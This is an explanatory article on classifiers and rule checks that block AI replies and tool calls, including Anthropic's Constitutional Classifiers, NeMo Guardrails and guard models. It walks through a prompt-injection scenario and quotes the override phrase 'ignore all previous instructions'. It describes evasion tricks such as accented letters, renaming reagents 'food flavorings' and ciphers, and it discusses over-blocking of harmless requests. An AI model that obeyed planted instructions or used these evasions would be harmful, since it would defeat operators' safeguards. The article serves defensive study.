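# Classifiers and Rule Checks That Block AI Outputs and Tool Calls as a Last Line of Defence

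## What a circuit breaker is in an AI deployment

In an AI service, a circuit breaker is an automatic check that stops a language model's reply or action before it takes effect, when some set condition holds. The model does not control whether the check fires. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents (models that operate other software as well as write text) add these checks because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. Some checks are a few lines of ordinary code that look for a fixed pattern. Others are trained models that score how likely a piece of text or a proposed action is to be forbidden.

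### One request, from prompt to delivery

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle its mail. The agent can open the mailbox, issue refunds and send messages. An employee asks it to go through this morning's complaints, refund anyone who qualifies, and write a summary. One of the complaints comes from a fraudster, who has added a line telling the agent to ignore the refund policy and pay 4,000 euros into a certain account. Security engineers call this kind of planted text a prompt injection.

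An input check inspects what the employee typed before the model receives it, and can stop the whole request. Adobe (2026), in a guide to ColdFusion, its platform for building web applications, suggests that developers write such checks for private keys, oversized prompts, restricted topics and prompt injection, among other things. Larger services use trained models for these checks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described its checks as separate AI systems that detect misuse and prevent the main model from responding. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, flagged prompts never reached Fable 5, and the user got either a refusal or an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also describes the handover to Opus 4.8.

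The employee's message is harmless and passes. The fraudster's line enters only when the agent opens the mailbox, so a check limited to the user's own words would miss it. Some services check more than those words. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the check for cybersecurity misuse on Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, covers memory, files, search results and connected tools. In this example, the shop has no such check, and the line gets through.

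As the model writes its reply, a further check can score the text so far. The model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a check built for Anthropic that gives a new score at every token. If the score goes above a set level, the system halts the reply, even in the middle of a sentence. This blocks the rest of the answer but can't take back what the user has already read. The shop's summary contains nothing forbidden, so the model keeps writing.

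The planted line then misleads the agent into issuing a tool call, which is a structured request by a model to run a program, send a message, change a file or act in some other way. This call names the refund program, the fraudster's account and the sum of 4,000 euros. No money has moved yet, because the model can only send a request to the software that moves it. That software can inspect the name of the tool and each of the values. The shop has given it a rule that no refund may exceed 200 euros, so it rejects the call.

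A filter on the agent's text would not have helped. An engineer writing on DZone described this problem with a guardrail on Bedrock, Amazon's AI platform. The guardrail screened the model's text, but an agent can write that it will scale a deployment safely and then call a delete function, which the text filter never checks.

A final check inspects the finished reply before delivery and can withhold it. It might look for card numbers, passages from the operator's confidential instructions, or claims that no source supports. inDepth.dev's *Building Model Armor*, a developer's account of such a pipeline, explains that outputs need checking even after careful input checks because a model can produce harmful content from a prompt that looks harmless, whether through planted text, manipulation spread over several turns, or plain error. That pipeline runs the same kinds of check on input and output,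 but with different levels of strictness.

Not every service needs all of this. A chatbot without tools doesn't need checks on tool calls, and a service that shows only complete replies can check each one once, before showing it.

### Where the name comes from

A household circuit breaker cuts the current when it exceeds what the wiring can safely carry. Unlike a fuse, which works only once, it can be used again after somebody resets it.

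Software engineers borrowed the term "circuit breaker" for a safeguard against failing remote services. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the idea. A program wraps its calls to a remote service in a small object that counts failures. In Fowler's example, the breaker trips after five timeouts without a success in between. Calls then return an error immediately, without reaching the service, until a later trial call succeeds. This keeps one failing service from tying up all the others that wait for it.

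AI developers borrowed the term "circuit breaker" and use it rather loosely. The software blog Tech with Aoun uses it both for services that fail and for models that misbehave. BreezeRMM, a software company, describes a breaker close to the original, which blocks all further tool calls in a session once a human has rejected three of an agent's proposed actions in a row. Most AI checks instead assess each item separately and block it or let it through, without counting earlier failures.

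The analogy is also imperfect because current has a known safe limit and a timeout either happened or did not, but whether a paragraph of chemistry gives real help to a poisoner is a matter of judgement. An AI check will therefore sometimes block harmless text and sometimes miss dangerous text, however well its makers build it.

Since 2024, "circuit breaker" has had a second meaning in AI research. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used the name for a training method that disrupts a model's internal states when the model starts to produce harmful content. They presented it as an alternative to input and output filters, which they considered cumbersome and often still open to attack. Below, "circuit breaker" always means a check outside the model's own judgement. The training method is called representation rerouting, which is Zou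 and colleagues' name for their main version of it, and it comes up only in the section on the model's own activations.

### Refusals, jailbreaks, rules and classifiers

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as questions about how to make nerve gas. These refusals come from the same network that generates the model's other responses, and clever wording can get around them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards forbid, for instance by presenting the question as fiction or writing it in a cipher.

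Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on nearly all the questions in a field rather than on a single one, and they argue that universal jailbreaks are the ones to fear. A novice who wants to make a chemical weapon needs many detailed answers, one for each stage of the work, and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works only now and then is of little use to them.

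The checks behind the refusals come in two basic forms. A rule check is a test that people write, such as a pattern match, a list of permitted values or the shop's limit of 200 euros. It always gives the same result for the same input, and anyone who reads the rule can see why. Rule checks work well for conditions that a programmer can state exactly, but much less well for identifying the topic of a conversation, since there are endless ways to word the same request.

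When a check depends on meaning, developers use a safety classifier, a trained model that scores text or actions by how likely they are to be forbidden. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores above it.

A classifier can make two kinds of error. It can flag a harmless item, which is a false positive, or let a forbidden item pass, which is a miss. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and recall is the share of forbidden items it catches. For a given classifier, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The table shows this with invented counts for a classifier that scores 100 forbidden and 1,000 harmless requests.

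| Threshold | Forbidden, caught | Forbidden, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 2 | 998 | 60% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 20 | 980 | 85% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 98 | 2 | 150 | 850 | 98% | 15% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches 13 more forbidden requests and turns away 130 more harmless ones. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what the 13 could have led to. For rude jokes it is a terrible one; for nerve gas an operator might well accept it. (In live traffic forbidden requests are usually far rarer than one in eleven, which makes the false alarms loom larger still.)

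The engineer on DZone found that the guardrail, when tuned to catch every dangerous action, had a false positive rate of 40%. It blocked commands that only listed things and routine configuration changes that deleted nothing. The engineer concluded that it would have made the agent useless within a day. This was one person's test of one product, and other classifiers do far better, but all of them face the same tradeoff between false positives and missed dangerous actions.

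### What "last line" means

A circuit breaker comes late in a sequence of defences. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the research institute GovAI, divides these defences into two groups. Developers shape the model itself by filtering its training data and by training its behaviour afterwards, and they surround the deployed model by monitoring how people use it and controlling who gets access. A check on a reply or a tool call belongs to the second group. It has something harmful to block only when the training has failed, because a jailbreak has succeeded or planted text has misled an agent.

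Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on a set of jailbreaks that they had kept out of the training data. The model alone refused 14% of them, which shows how weak refusals can be on their own. The model with classifiers refused more than 95%. Of every 100 attempts, about 86 got past the model's own refusals, and the classifiers stopped at least 81 of those. The attacks came from an automated test set, not from people adapting to the classifiers' replies, so we can't infer much from these figures about how the system would fare against someone who did adapt.

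The check also has to act before the harm is done, so the software around the classifier matters as much as the classifier itself. In an earlier test by Sharma and colleagues, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the harmful content. A fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the flag. Tool calls leave even less room for delay, because nobody can unsend a message or count on recovering a payment.

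The circuit breaker is the last safeguard the AI service itself can apply before its output takes effect. Calling it the last line of defence is a slight exaggeration, because the shop's bank may query an odd transfer, and a would-be poisoner still has to get hold of the chemicals.

Monitoring after the event is a different job from blocking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate items, next to alignment and sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment). Anthropic drew a similar line when it put stricter protections on its model Claude Opus 4. Classifiers block a narrow class of weapons-related content in real time, while Anthropic uses offline classifiers, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and exchanges of threat intelligence to find the jailbreaks that got through. An offline system can run slowly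 and compare many conversations, and it can flag generously because no user is waiting for an answer. The operator may then close an account or train a better classifier, but only after the user has received the answer.

### The two questions for the evidence

Anyone who claims that these checks work should be able to say how much determined misuse they stop and how much they hinder people who mean no harm.

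A determined attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again, hundreds of times if the goal is valuable enough, so a high catch rate on a fixed list of attacks overstates how well the check works. Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards, is a more realistic test. Checks burden ordinary users mainly by refusing harmless requests, but they also require extra computing. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Several independent organisations also reported that they could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards refused some of their test prompts or sent them to the weaker model.

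How much misuse a check stops and how often it refuses legitimate requests need to be measured on the same system at the same threshold, since a check that blocked everything would stop all misuse. Sharma and colleagues did not quite do this. Their red-teamers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on a prototype that refused far more than later versions did. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals on live traffic, but its reported jailbreak results came from automated tests.

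*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported both how well a single system, also at Anthropic, resisted attack and how often it flagged live traffic. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden test questions. Over a month of live traffic, which the system scored without blocking anything, it flagged 0.05% of requests. Both results are strong, but they are a company's figures for its own safeguard, and they concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary users ask about. There is no reason to expect false alarms to be as rare in cybersecurity, where an attacker and a defender may ask for the same code.

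## Rule checks on text

The shop's 200-euro limit is easy to enforce because a refund amount is a number. Free text is harder to check, since a word can be spelled in many ways and sixteen digits can be a bank card or an invoice number. A careful rule check converts the text to a standard form, looks for matches, tests whether each match is genuine, and returns a verdict with a reason.

### From raw text to verdict

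Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) demonstrates a rule that blocks "ignore all previous instructions", a stock phrase from prompt injections. The rule is case-insensitive, so it blocked the phrase with a capital I. Rob Geada, who wrote the demonstration, then changed one letter to make "Ignóre", and the message passed. A language model can usually read past the accent, but the rule treats ó and o as different characters.

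Normalising text before matching closes such gaps. The software converts everything to lower case, collapses runs of spaces, deletes invisible characters and applies a standard form of Unicode, the catalogue that assigns a number to every character. A common form, NFKC, turns full-width and stylised letters into plain ones. It does not change ó, so a developer who wants to defeat Geada's trick must also split letters from their accents and discard the accents. Even then, a Cyrillic о, which looks like the Latin letter, goes undetected unless the developer adds a table of look-alikes. Discarding accents can also cause false matches. Without its tilde, the Spanish word for "year" becomes the word for "anus", which may well be on a profanity filter's list.

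The software then compares the normalised text with a list of words or with regular expressions, a compact notation for describing patterns of characters. NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration* gives an expression for card numbers that matches four groups of four digits, with an optional space or hyphen between groups. If a rule for "password" accepts only whole words, it misses "passwords". Accepting any occurrence can match too much. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a keyword detector in which "harm" matches "harmless" and "drug" matches "drugstore".

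Software can check some matches with arithmetic. The last digit of a card number is a check digit, calculated from the others with the Luhn formula. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. The standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30. Changing the last digit to 2 gives 31, so the software can drop the match. This test removes about nine in ten accidental matches and keeps every correctly written card number. NVIDIA's sample pattern doesn't include it, so it would block a sixteen-digit invoice number as if it were a card number.

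NVIDIA's check returns a yes or no, the text, and the patterns that matched. If a prompt or reply matches, the system sends a fixed refusal and stops. If the match is in a document fetched as background for the model, the system drops that passage and continues. In Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails*, the operator can choose for each word whether to reject the request or replace the word with asterisks. Logging the matched text can expose sensitive data such as card numbers. The workflow software ByteChef logs which detector fired, how many matches it found and what kind of data they were, but not the matched text.

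### A rule that overrides a language model

Temporal, a company whose software runs multi-step programs, has published a worked example in which a rule and a language model disagree. In *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, last updated in August 2026, a program moderates users' posts. Claude must label each post "safe", "review" or "block".

One post praises a product and gives an email address for a special deal. Claude labels it safe, reasoning that it is promotional but does not appear harmful. The program then applies hard rules that look for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses. The post matches the email pattern, so the program changes the verdict to "block". It records the reason (an email address, which violates the privacy policy) alongside Claude's label and reasoning, so a reviewer can see both.

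Claude's judgement was reasonable enough. The post is harmless, but it breaks a house rule about contact details, which Claude didn't mention in its stated reasoning.

The rules can only make a verdict stricter. If a post containing an ordinary email address tricks Claude into labelling it "safe", the program still blocks it. But nothing corrects Claude when it wrongly blocks a post, and the email rule also makes errors. It would block a post that quotes the company's public support address, and it would pass an address spelled out with "at" and "dot".

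Temporal's program pays for a model call on every post, even when a pattern check alone could have decided the outcome. Conductor's *LLM guardrails*, from the makers of another workflow system, runs the pattern check first to avoid paying for those calls. The drawback is that posts blocked by the pattern check have no model verdict on record.

### Blocklists, permitted values and known material

A blocklist is the simplest rule check, and its errors are the easiest to see. NYU's *Banned* describes how the computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt found a blocklist of 1,170 words in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. GitHub had stored the list as hashes, codes computed from the words, so that the software could check for the words without displaying them. The list contained offensive terms, but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "socialist". In a GitHub discussion titled *Copilot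 stops working on gender*, programmers complained that the assistant stopped working on code containing "gender" or "sex", words that medical records software is likely to need.

Names are an even worse fit because many people share them. In December 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off a conversation whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. In a report copied in the AI Incident Database, Ars Technica traced the behaviour to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The blocked names caused no trouble for developers using OpenAI's API, so the filter was evidently in the chat product, not the model. OpenAI soon unblocked "David Mayer", but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still produced an error.

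An operator can also list what may pass and block everything else. ByteChef offers a list of permitted web hosts, so a link to any other host counts as a violation. Temporal's program also restricts format, by making Claude answer through a fixed form with three possible labels. Limits on a tool call's arguments, such as the shop's cap on refunds, are another example. This approach works when the acceptable answers are few and easy to list. Permitted topics are harder to check by rule, since recognising a topic usually takes a model. OpenAI's *How to use guardrails* describes using checks to detect off-topic questions and then telling the user what the assistant can help with.

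Another kind of rule compares the output with stored material. Salva's *How GitHub Copilot handles data* explains that Copilot can filter out suggestions that match public code. Exact comparison takes little compute and the matches it finds are rarely wrong, but a light edit can defeat it. The online guide *Agentic Software Engineering* describes how Copilot reproduced a known routine with translated variable names while the filter was on.

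### NeMo Guardrails and dialogue rules

Geada's pattern check ran on NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA that applies rules to the course of a conversation as well as to single messages. According to NVIDIA's *Rails Overview*, developers can attach checks, called "rails", to the prompt, the reply, retrieved documents, tool calls and the dialogue.

Developers write dialogue flows in Colang, a small programming language made for the purpose. A pharmacy might write a flow in which any question about doses leads to an offer to call a pharmacist. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), the paper that introduced the toolkit, describes the toolkit's runtime as a proxy that sits between the application and the model and enforces the flows.

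A language model helps decide what happens next in a written flow, so the outcome is not fully deterministic. According to *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), the toolkit finds the flows most similar to the current exchange, combines them into an example, and gives it to a language model, which proposes the next step. A customer who words a question about doses unusually may therefore end up outside the pharmacy's flow. *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024) adds that the toolkit lacked controls on cost, so a simple request could cost much more than expected. Both accounts concern early versions. The toolkit's developers recommended combining it with the model's trained refusals where possible rather than using it alone, especially for safety.

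### Speed, repeatability and resistance to persuasion

Geada's single-pattern check took about 6 milliseconds, compared with roughly 90 for a small classifier on the same laptop. This difference matters most while a reply is streaming. The content-management system Umbraco runs pattern checks during streaming and model-based checks after the reply is complete.

A planted line such as "the safety team has approved this message" might sway a language model that acts as a judge, but it has no effect on a regular expression. For this reason, Corll (2026) argues in *The Mirror Design Pattern* that the first check in a pipeline should not be a model that follows instructions, because such a model gives the attacker one more thing to manipulate. But a regular expression always gives the same result for the same text, so an attacker who finds a spelling that gets through can reuse it until somebody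 edits the rule.

### Patterns compared with trained classifiers

After the accent trick, Geada wrote a broader set of 35 patterns. It blocked three blunt attacks but missed all four subtler ones, including a hypothetical question about what the model would say if it had no restrictions. It also blocked four harmless prompts, including one about entering recovery mode on a laptop and one asking to roleplay as a kobold in Dungeons and Dragons. A small classifier from the security company ProtectAI classified 12 of the 13 test prompts correctly. Geada had picked several of the prompts to expose the patterns' weaknesses, so the score is weak evidence of error rates in ordinary use.

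Keyword scores can rate a refusal as more harmful than a dangerous answer. The detector in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* gave a polite refusal a harm score of 30 because it contained "harmful", "illegal" and "address". A dangerous answer that used none of the listed words would score 0. A successful attack could therefore lower the harm score, because the refusals containing those words would disappear.

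Two studies from 2026 measured the gap between handwritten patterns and trained models in detecting prompt injection. Corll compared 75 handwritten patterns, Meta's neural classifier Prompt Guard 2, and a simple linear classifier on 248 attacks and 276 harmless texts in four languages. Corll had trained the linear classifier on 5,000 examples to weigh short runs of characters. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) compared a pattern filter with three public classifiers and with a small language model trained for the task. It used 659 records, each consisting of a user's question and a retrieved text that might contain planted instructions.

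| Test | Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corll | 75 patterns | 14.1% | not reported |
| Corll | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 44.4% | 5.1% |
| Corll | Linear classifier | 96.0% | 11.2% |
| Rai | Pattern filter | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| Rai | Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% |
| Rai | Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Rai | ProtectAI classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Rai | Tuned small model | 99.4% | 2.6% |

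When Corll's patterns flagged a text, they were right 99.2% of the time, which does not quite fit the stated test set. Catching 14.1% of 248 attacks means 35 correct flags, and a single false alarm would lower the share of correct flags to 97.2%. Corll probably scored the patterns on a larger collection, so their row is less comparable with the other two than it looks. The linear classifier also ran in under a millisecond and can't be prompted, so those advantages aren't unique to handwritten rules.

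A trained classifier isn't always a better detector than a pattern filter. In Rai's test, the pattern filter beat Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, on both measures. Prompt-Guard-86M caught more attacks than the patterns but also flagged most of the harmless texts. Classifiers trained specifically for prompt injection clearly did best, though the top one, Rai's tuned model, had an advantage because its training data came from the same generator as the test data.

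Rai also built 120 pairs of texts in which the same sentence is harmless in one text and malicious in the other. For example, "Delete all previous output" is normal in a disk utility's manual but suspicious in a news item that an assistant has fetched. The pattern filter classified both texts correctly in 17.5% of pairs, ProtectAI's classifier in 54.2% and the tuned model in 75.0%. Classifiers therefore share some of the pattern filter's difficulty with context. Among harmless security documents that quote or discuss attacks, Corll's linear classifier flagged 51.9% and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%.

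All of these figures depend heavily on the wording of the test. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that another set of patterns caught 97.8% of attacks on a benchmark made up mostly of stock phrases that the patterns explicitly targeted. The patterns' false positive rate was 0.9% on one collection of harmless prompts and 31.8% on a different benchmark. Recall for handwritten patterns ranges from 14% to 98% across three tests, and it depends at least as much on whether the attacks use the expected phrases as on the patterns themselves. Recall for ProtectAI's classifier also varied widely, from 48.0% in an earlier test by Corll to 88.8% in Rai's.

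A long list of terms can reach high recall on a technical subject if the operator accepts many false alarms. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a list of 6,178 specialist terms to help remove biology that might help with weapons from a model's training data. Documents containing at least two of the terms went to a trained classifier, and more than 90% of documents passed without that second check. The list caught about 98% of the target documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on target, depending on the test set. The target documents were mostly scientific papers, whose authors, unlike someone trying to get past a filter, had no reason to avoid the usual terms.

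A list of dangerous terms may add little when a good classifier already reads all the text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested ways to filter training data. The method that needed the least compute flagged documents by their density of dangerous names and terms. Combining it with a trained classifier did not consistently beat the classifier alone, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents that contained those terms.

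## Training a classifier to recognise forbidden content

A safety classifier learns what to flag from labelled examples. Real examples are scarce for the most dangerous subjects because very few people ask a chatbot, for example, how to purify nerve gas. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic therefore had a language model write the examples, following rules that people had written in plain English. They called the resulting systems Constitutional Classifiers and described the method in unusual detail, though they left out some parts for security reasons.

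### From written rules to training examples

The written rules are called the "constitution". The one for chemical weapons covers Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It forbids help with acquiring these chemicals, producing them, preparing them for release, building them into a weapon, or evading export controls and suppliers' checks on orders. A second list describes what the classifier should allow, such as the chemistry of baking and school laboratory procedures.

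A "helpful-only" model, which its developer has trained to comply with any request, then writes questions for the entries on both lists, along with harmful and harmless replies. The model still sometimes refuses, so another model filters out refusals labelled "harmful", which would teach the classifier to flag refusals. Sharma and colleagues also added ordinary harmless conversations from contractors rather than Anthropic's users.

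The next step, augmentation, turns each example into many. Software translates or rewords the example, changes the operator's instructions that precede it, wraps it in a known style of jailbreak, or combines several of these changes. Each version keeps the original label because the meaning stays the same. A question about purifying a nerve agent is still forbidden in French or as a line in a screenplay. In tests at a fixed false positive rate, classifiers generally caught more attacks when training used more of these transformations. Larger training sets and larger classifiers also helped.

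More data did not always help. For the first prototype, Sharma and colleagues also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones, and this improved the classifiers. They left this data out of the later chemical-weapons version because its supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden ones, which made the labels less clear.

Written rules make it fairly easy to change what the classifier covers, since a developer can add a category, generate new examples and retrain. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first live version, on Claude Opus 4, which initially covered only biological weapons. The classifier's constitution had three parts: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be permissible but touch on the same dangerous subjects. When somebody finds a new jailbreak, a language model can generate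 many variants of it as further training data. Anthropic aimed to strengthen the classifiers this way within days or weeks, and found that the method works best against attacks similar to those already seen.

### Harmless examples close to the boundary

A classifier's training data needs to include harmless examples that resemble the forbidden ones. If the forbidden examples were all about nerve agents and the harmless ones were all gardening tips, a classifier could get every example right by flagging all chemistry. It would then flag a chemistry student's harmless questions too.

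Some odd entries in Sharma and colleagues' harmless list seem intended to stop the classifier from flagging text just because it contains words such as "purify" or "scale up". The forbidden list covers purifying chemicals, scaling up their production, ordering controlled substances and developing release systems for a weapon. The harmless list includes purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production, ordering a product on Amazon and developing release systems for a computer program.

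The harmless list also includes counterfeiting money, hacking into hospitals and planning an assassination, even though Anthropic doesn't consider these acceptable. This classifier is meant to detect chemical weapons, and without such examples it might learn to flag anything sinister. Other safeguards have to deal with these other harms.

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers without the harmless list, keeping only the pool of ordinary conversations. Including the list improved robustness against jailbreaks by over 40%. Harmless examples help to catch harmful requests because of the threshold. If a classifier gives high scores to harmless chemistry, the operator must raise the threshold to keep false alarms down, and more attacks then score below it. Leaving out any one of three groups of examples (harmless chemistry, crimes unrelated to chemistry, and everyday topics) also made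 the classifiers worse.

The classifiers still wrongly flagged many harmless questions in advanced chemistry. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. A research chemist would therefore have had questions flagged far more often than the average user. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors, so the errors were probably due in part to the smaller models' limited ability in chemistry.

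### Fine-tuning and the choice of threshold

Anthropic's input classifier is a language model. A template surrounds the conversation with instructions for judging whether any of it seeks or gives help with chemical weapons, and ends with the unfinished sentence "The dialog was". Fine-tuning trains the model to continue with "harmful" or "not harmful", and the probabilities of these continuations determine the score. Under the instructions, the model must also flag any attempt to set up a cipher, whatever the cipher hides, and any text too garbled to understand.

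Fine-tuning worked best when it started from a base model, which has had no training as an assistant. A model trained as an assistant has already learned other criteria for harm, so it might classify all talk of explosives as forbidden when the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

Instead of training a classifier, a developer could prompt a capable model to classify content. Sharma and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using instructions alone, instructions with step-by-step reasoning, and instructions with 32 examples. All three versions stopped fewer jailbreaks and cost more than classifiers fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

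The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the system was allowed to flag at most 5% of single questions and to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate in longer conversations. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, it was allowed to add at most 5 percentage points to the refusal rate.

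This January 2025 system added an estimated 23.7% to compute and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. The compute estimate was based on token prices and assumed that the classifier read each finished reply once instead of scoring it while the model was writing it. Nearly all of the estimated increase came from reading prompts, because the average prompt was about 30 times as long as the average reply. Anthropic puts the extra compute for its January 2026 system at roughly 1%.

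### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

Chat services show a reply as the model produces it. Holding the whole reply back until a classifier has read it would be safer but would make users wait. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues therefore estimates after each token, from the text so far, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful.

This classifier has a "value head", a small extra layer that converts the network's internal state at each token into a number between 0 and 1. The input classifier's fill-in-the-sentence method was more accurate in tests, but the value head made streaming simpler because the classifier doesn't have to generate any text.

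Each reply in the training data has one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text. At each token, the classifier estimates the probability p that the reply is harmful. The penalty is −log(p) if the reply is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless, so it is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. The training loss is the sum of these penalties over all tokens, plus a term for next-token prediction that helps prevent overfitting.

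There are two natural choices for p: the score s at the current token, or m, the highest score so far. The second matches how the system works in use, because a stop is final and a low score later can't undo it. Suppose a harmless reply gets scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. The highest scores so far are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, so the training procedure penalises the spike twice and gives no credit for the recovery. But this choice made training unstable, since only the highest-scoring token receives any correction. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the two:

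p = (1 − ω)s + ωm

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, so the classifier first learns from every token and then gradually shifts to the rule applied in use.

The output classifier may still stop a reply too late, after harmful text has already appeared. To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts and cut off each flagged reply at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold. A language model compared what remained with an unguarded model's answers and judged 117 of the shortened replies harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

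*PGuard* (2026) presents a guard that, in its tests, computes a score every ten tokens instead of at every token. This saves some computation but lets a few more words out before each check.

### Prompt, reply or whole exchange

A classifier that reads only the prompt can act before the model writes anything, but it has to predict what the reply will contain. The same question about a toxin might lead to a textbook paragraph or a usable procedure. A classifier that reads only the reply assesses the text that would reach the user, without seeing the attacker's persuasive framing, but it can miss meaning that depends on the prompt.

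Anthropic's first system used one classifier for prompts and another for outputs, and attackers found ways to get past both. In one of Anthropic's examples, a prompt tells the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". An output classifier that isn't given the prompt can then label the answer as harmless advice on using food flavourings.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the prompt as context. They found that their existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges, so they used it without special training.

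The change made the safeguards about 50% more expensive than the earlier pair, because a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced the smaller one that had read the replies. Red-teamers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt. They found only two in the exchange classifier, compared with about four expected at the old rate, so luck may explain part of the gain. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of live traffic, compared with 0.073% for the pair. Anthropic later cut the cost by having cheaper detectors screen the traffic first.

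A classifier that reads the prompt is exposed to whatever an attacker writes there. An operator who worries about this can also run a classifier that reads only the reply, an option Cunningham and colleagues mention but did not test.

### Guard models that anyone can download

Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop its own models from helping with a few kinds of weapon. A company that runs a public chatbot will also want to catch threats, sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, and it can download a ready-made classifier, usually called a guard model. The table compares three guard models with Anthropic's approach.

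| Classifier | Input | Output | How to change what it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | Prompt, reply or both | A score, updated as the reply grows | Edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain |
| Llama Guard | A list of harm categories and a conversation | "Safe" or "unsafe", with the categories violated | Edit the list, with uncertain results, or retrain |
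| gpt-oss-safeguard | A written policy and some content | A verdict with reasoning | Edit the policy |
| GLiGuard | A list of tasks and labels, and some text | A probability for each label | Choose among its existing labels, or retrain |

Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, set the pattern for most later guard models. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), it is a language model that takes the list of harms as part of its prompt, so an operator can swap in another list. *TRACE* (2026), however, classes every version of Llama Guard as lacking support for custom categories. Both descriptions may be fair. Anyone can edit the list, but Meta trained the model on examples of its own categories, so it may not apply a new one well.

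The models have grown since then, and their training sets have grown much faster. *TRACE* lists 13,997 training examples for the first Llama Guard, which had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Llama Guard 4, from 2025, has 12 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has versions with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.19 million examples. YuFeng-XGuard, from 2026, was trained on 2.8 million. It explains its verdicts and accepts custom categories.

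According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard*, the model can judge a prompt alone or a reply, covers 119 languages, and labels content safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" is for content that some operators would allow and others would not. How this label is counted affects test scores, which researchers usually report as F1. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are forbidden, and is high only when both are high. In *RealGuard* (2026), the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 83.7% on prompts when "controversial" counted as safe and 76.5% when it counted as unsafe. On replies, it had 79.1% when the label counted as safe and 81.3% when it counted as unsafe. The ranking of guard models can therefore depend on how an operator chooses to treat "controversial" content.

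### A policy supplied at run time

A conventional classifier infers the policy it enforces from thousands of labelled examples, so every change to the policy requires more examples and more training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes the written policy as input with each item, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and start using it the same day.

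The model comes in two sizes, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and follows an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts.

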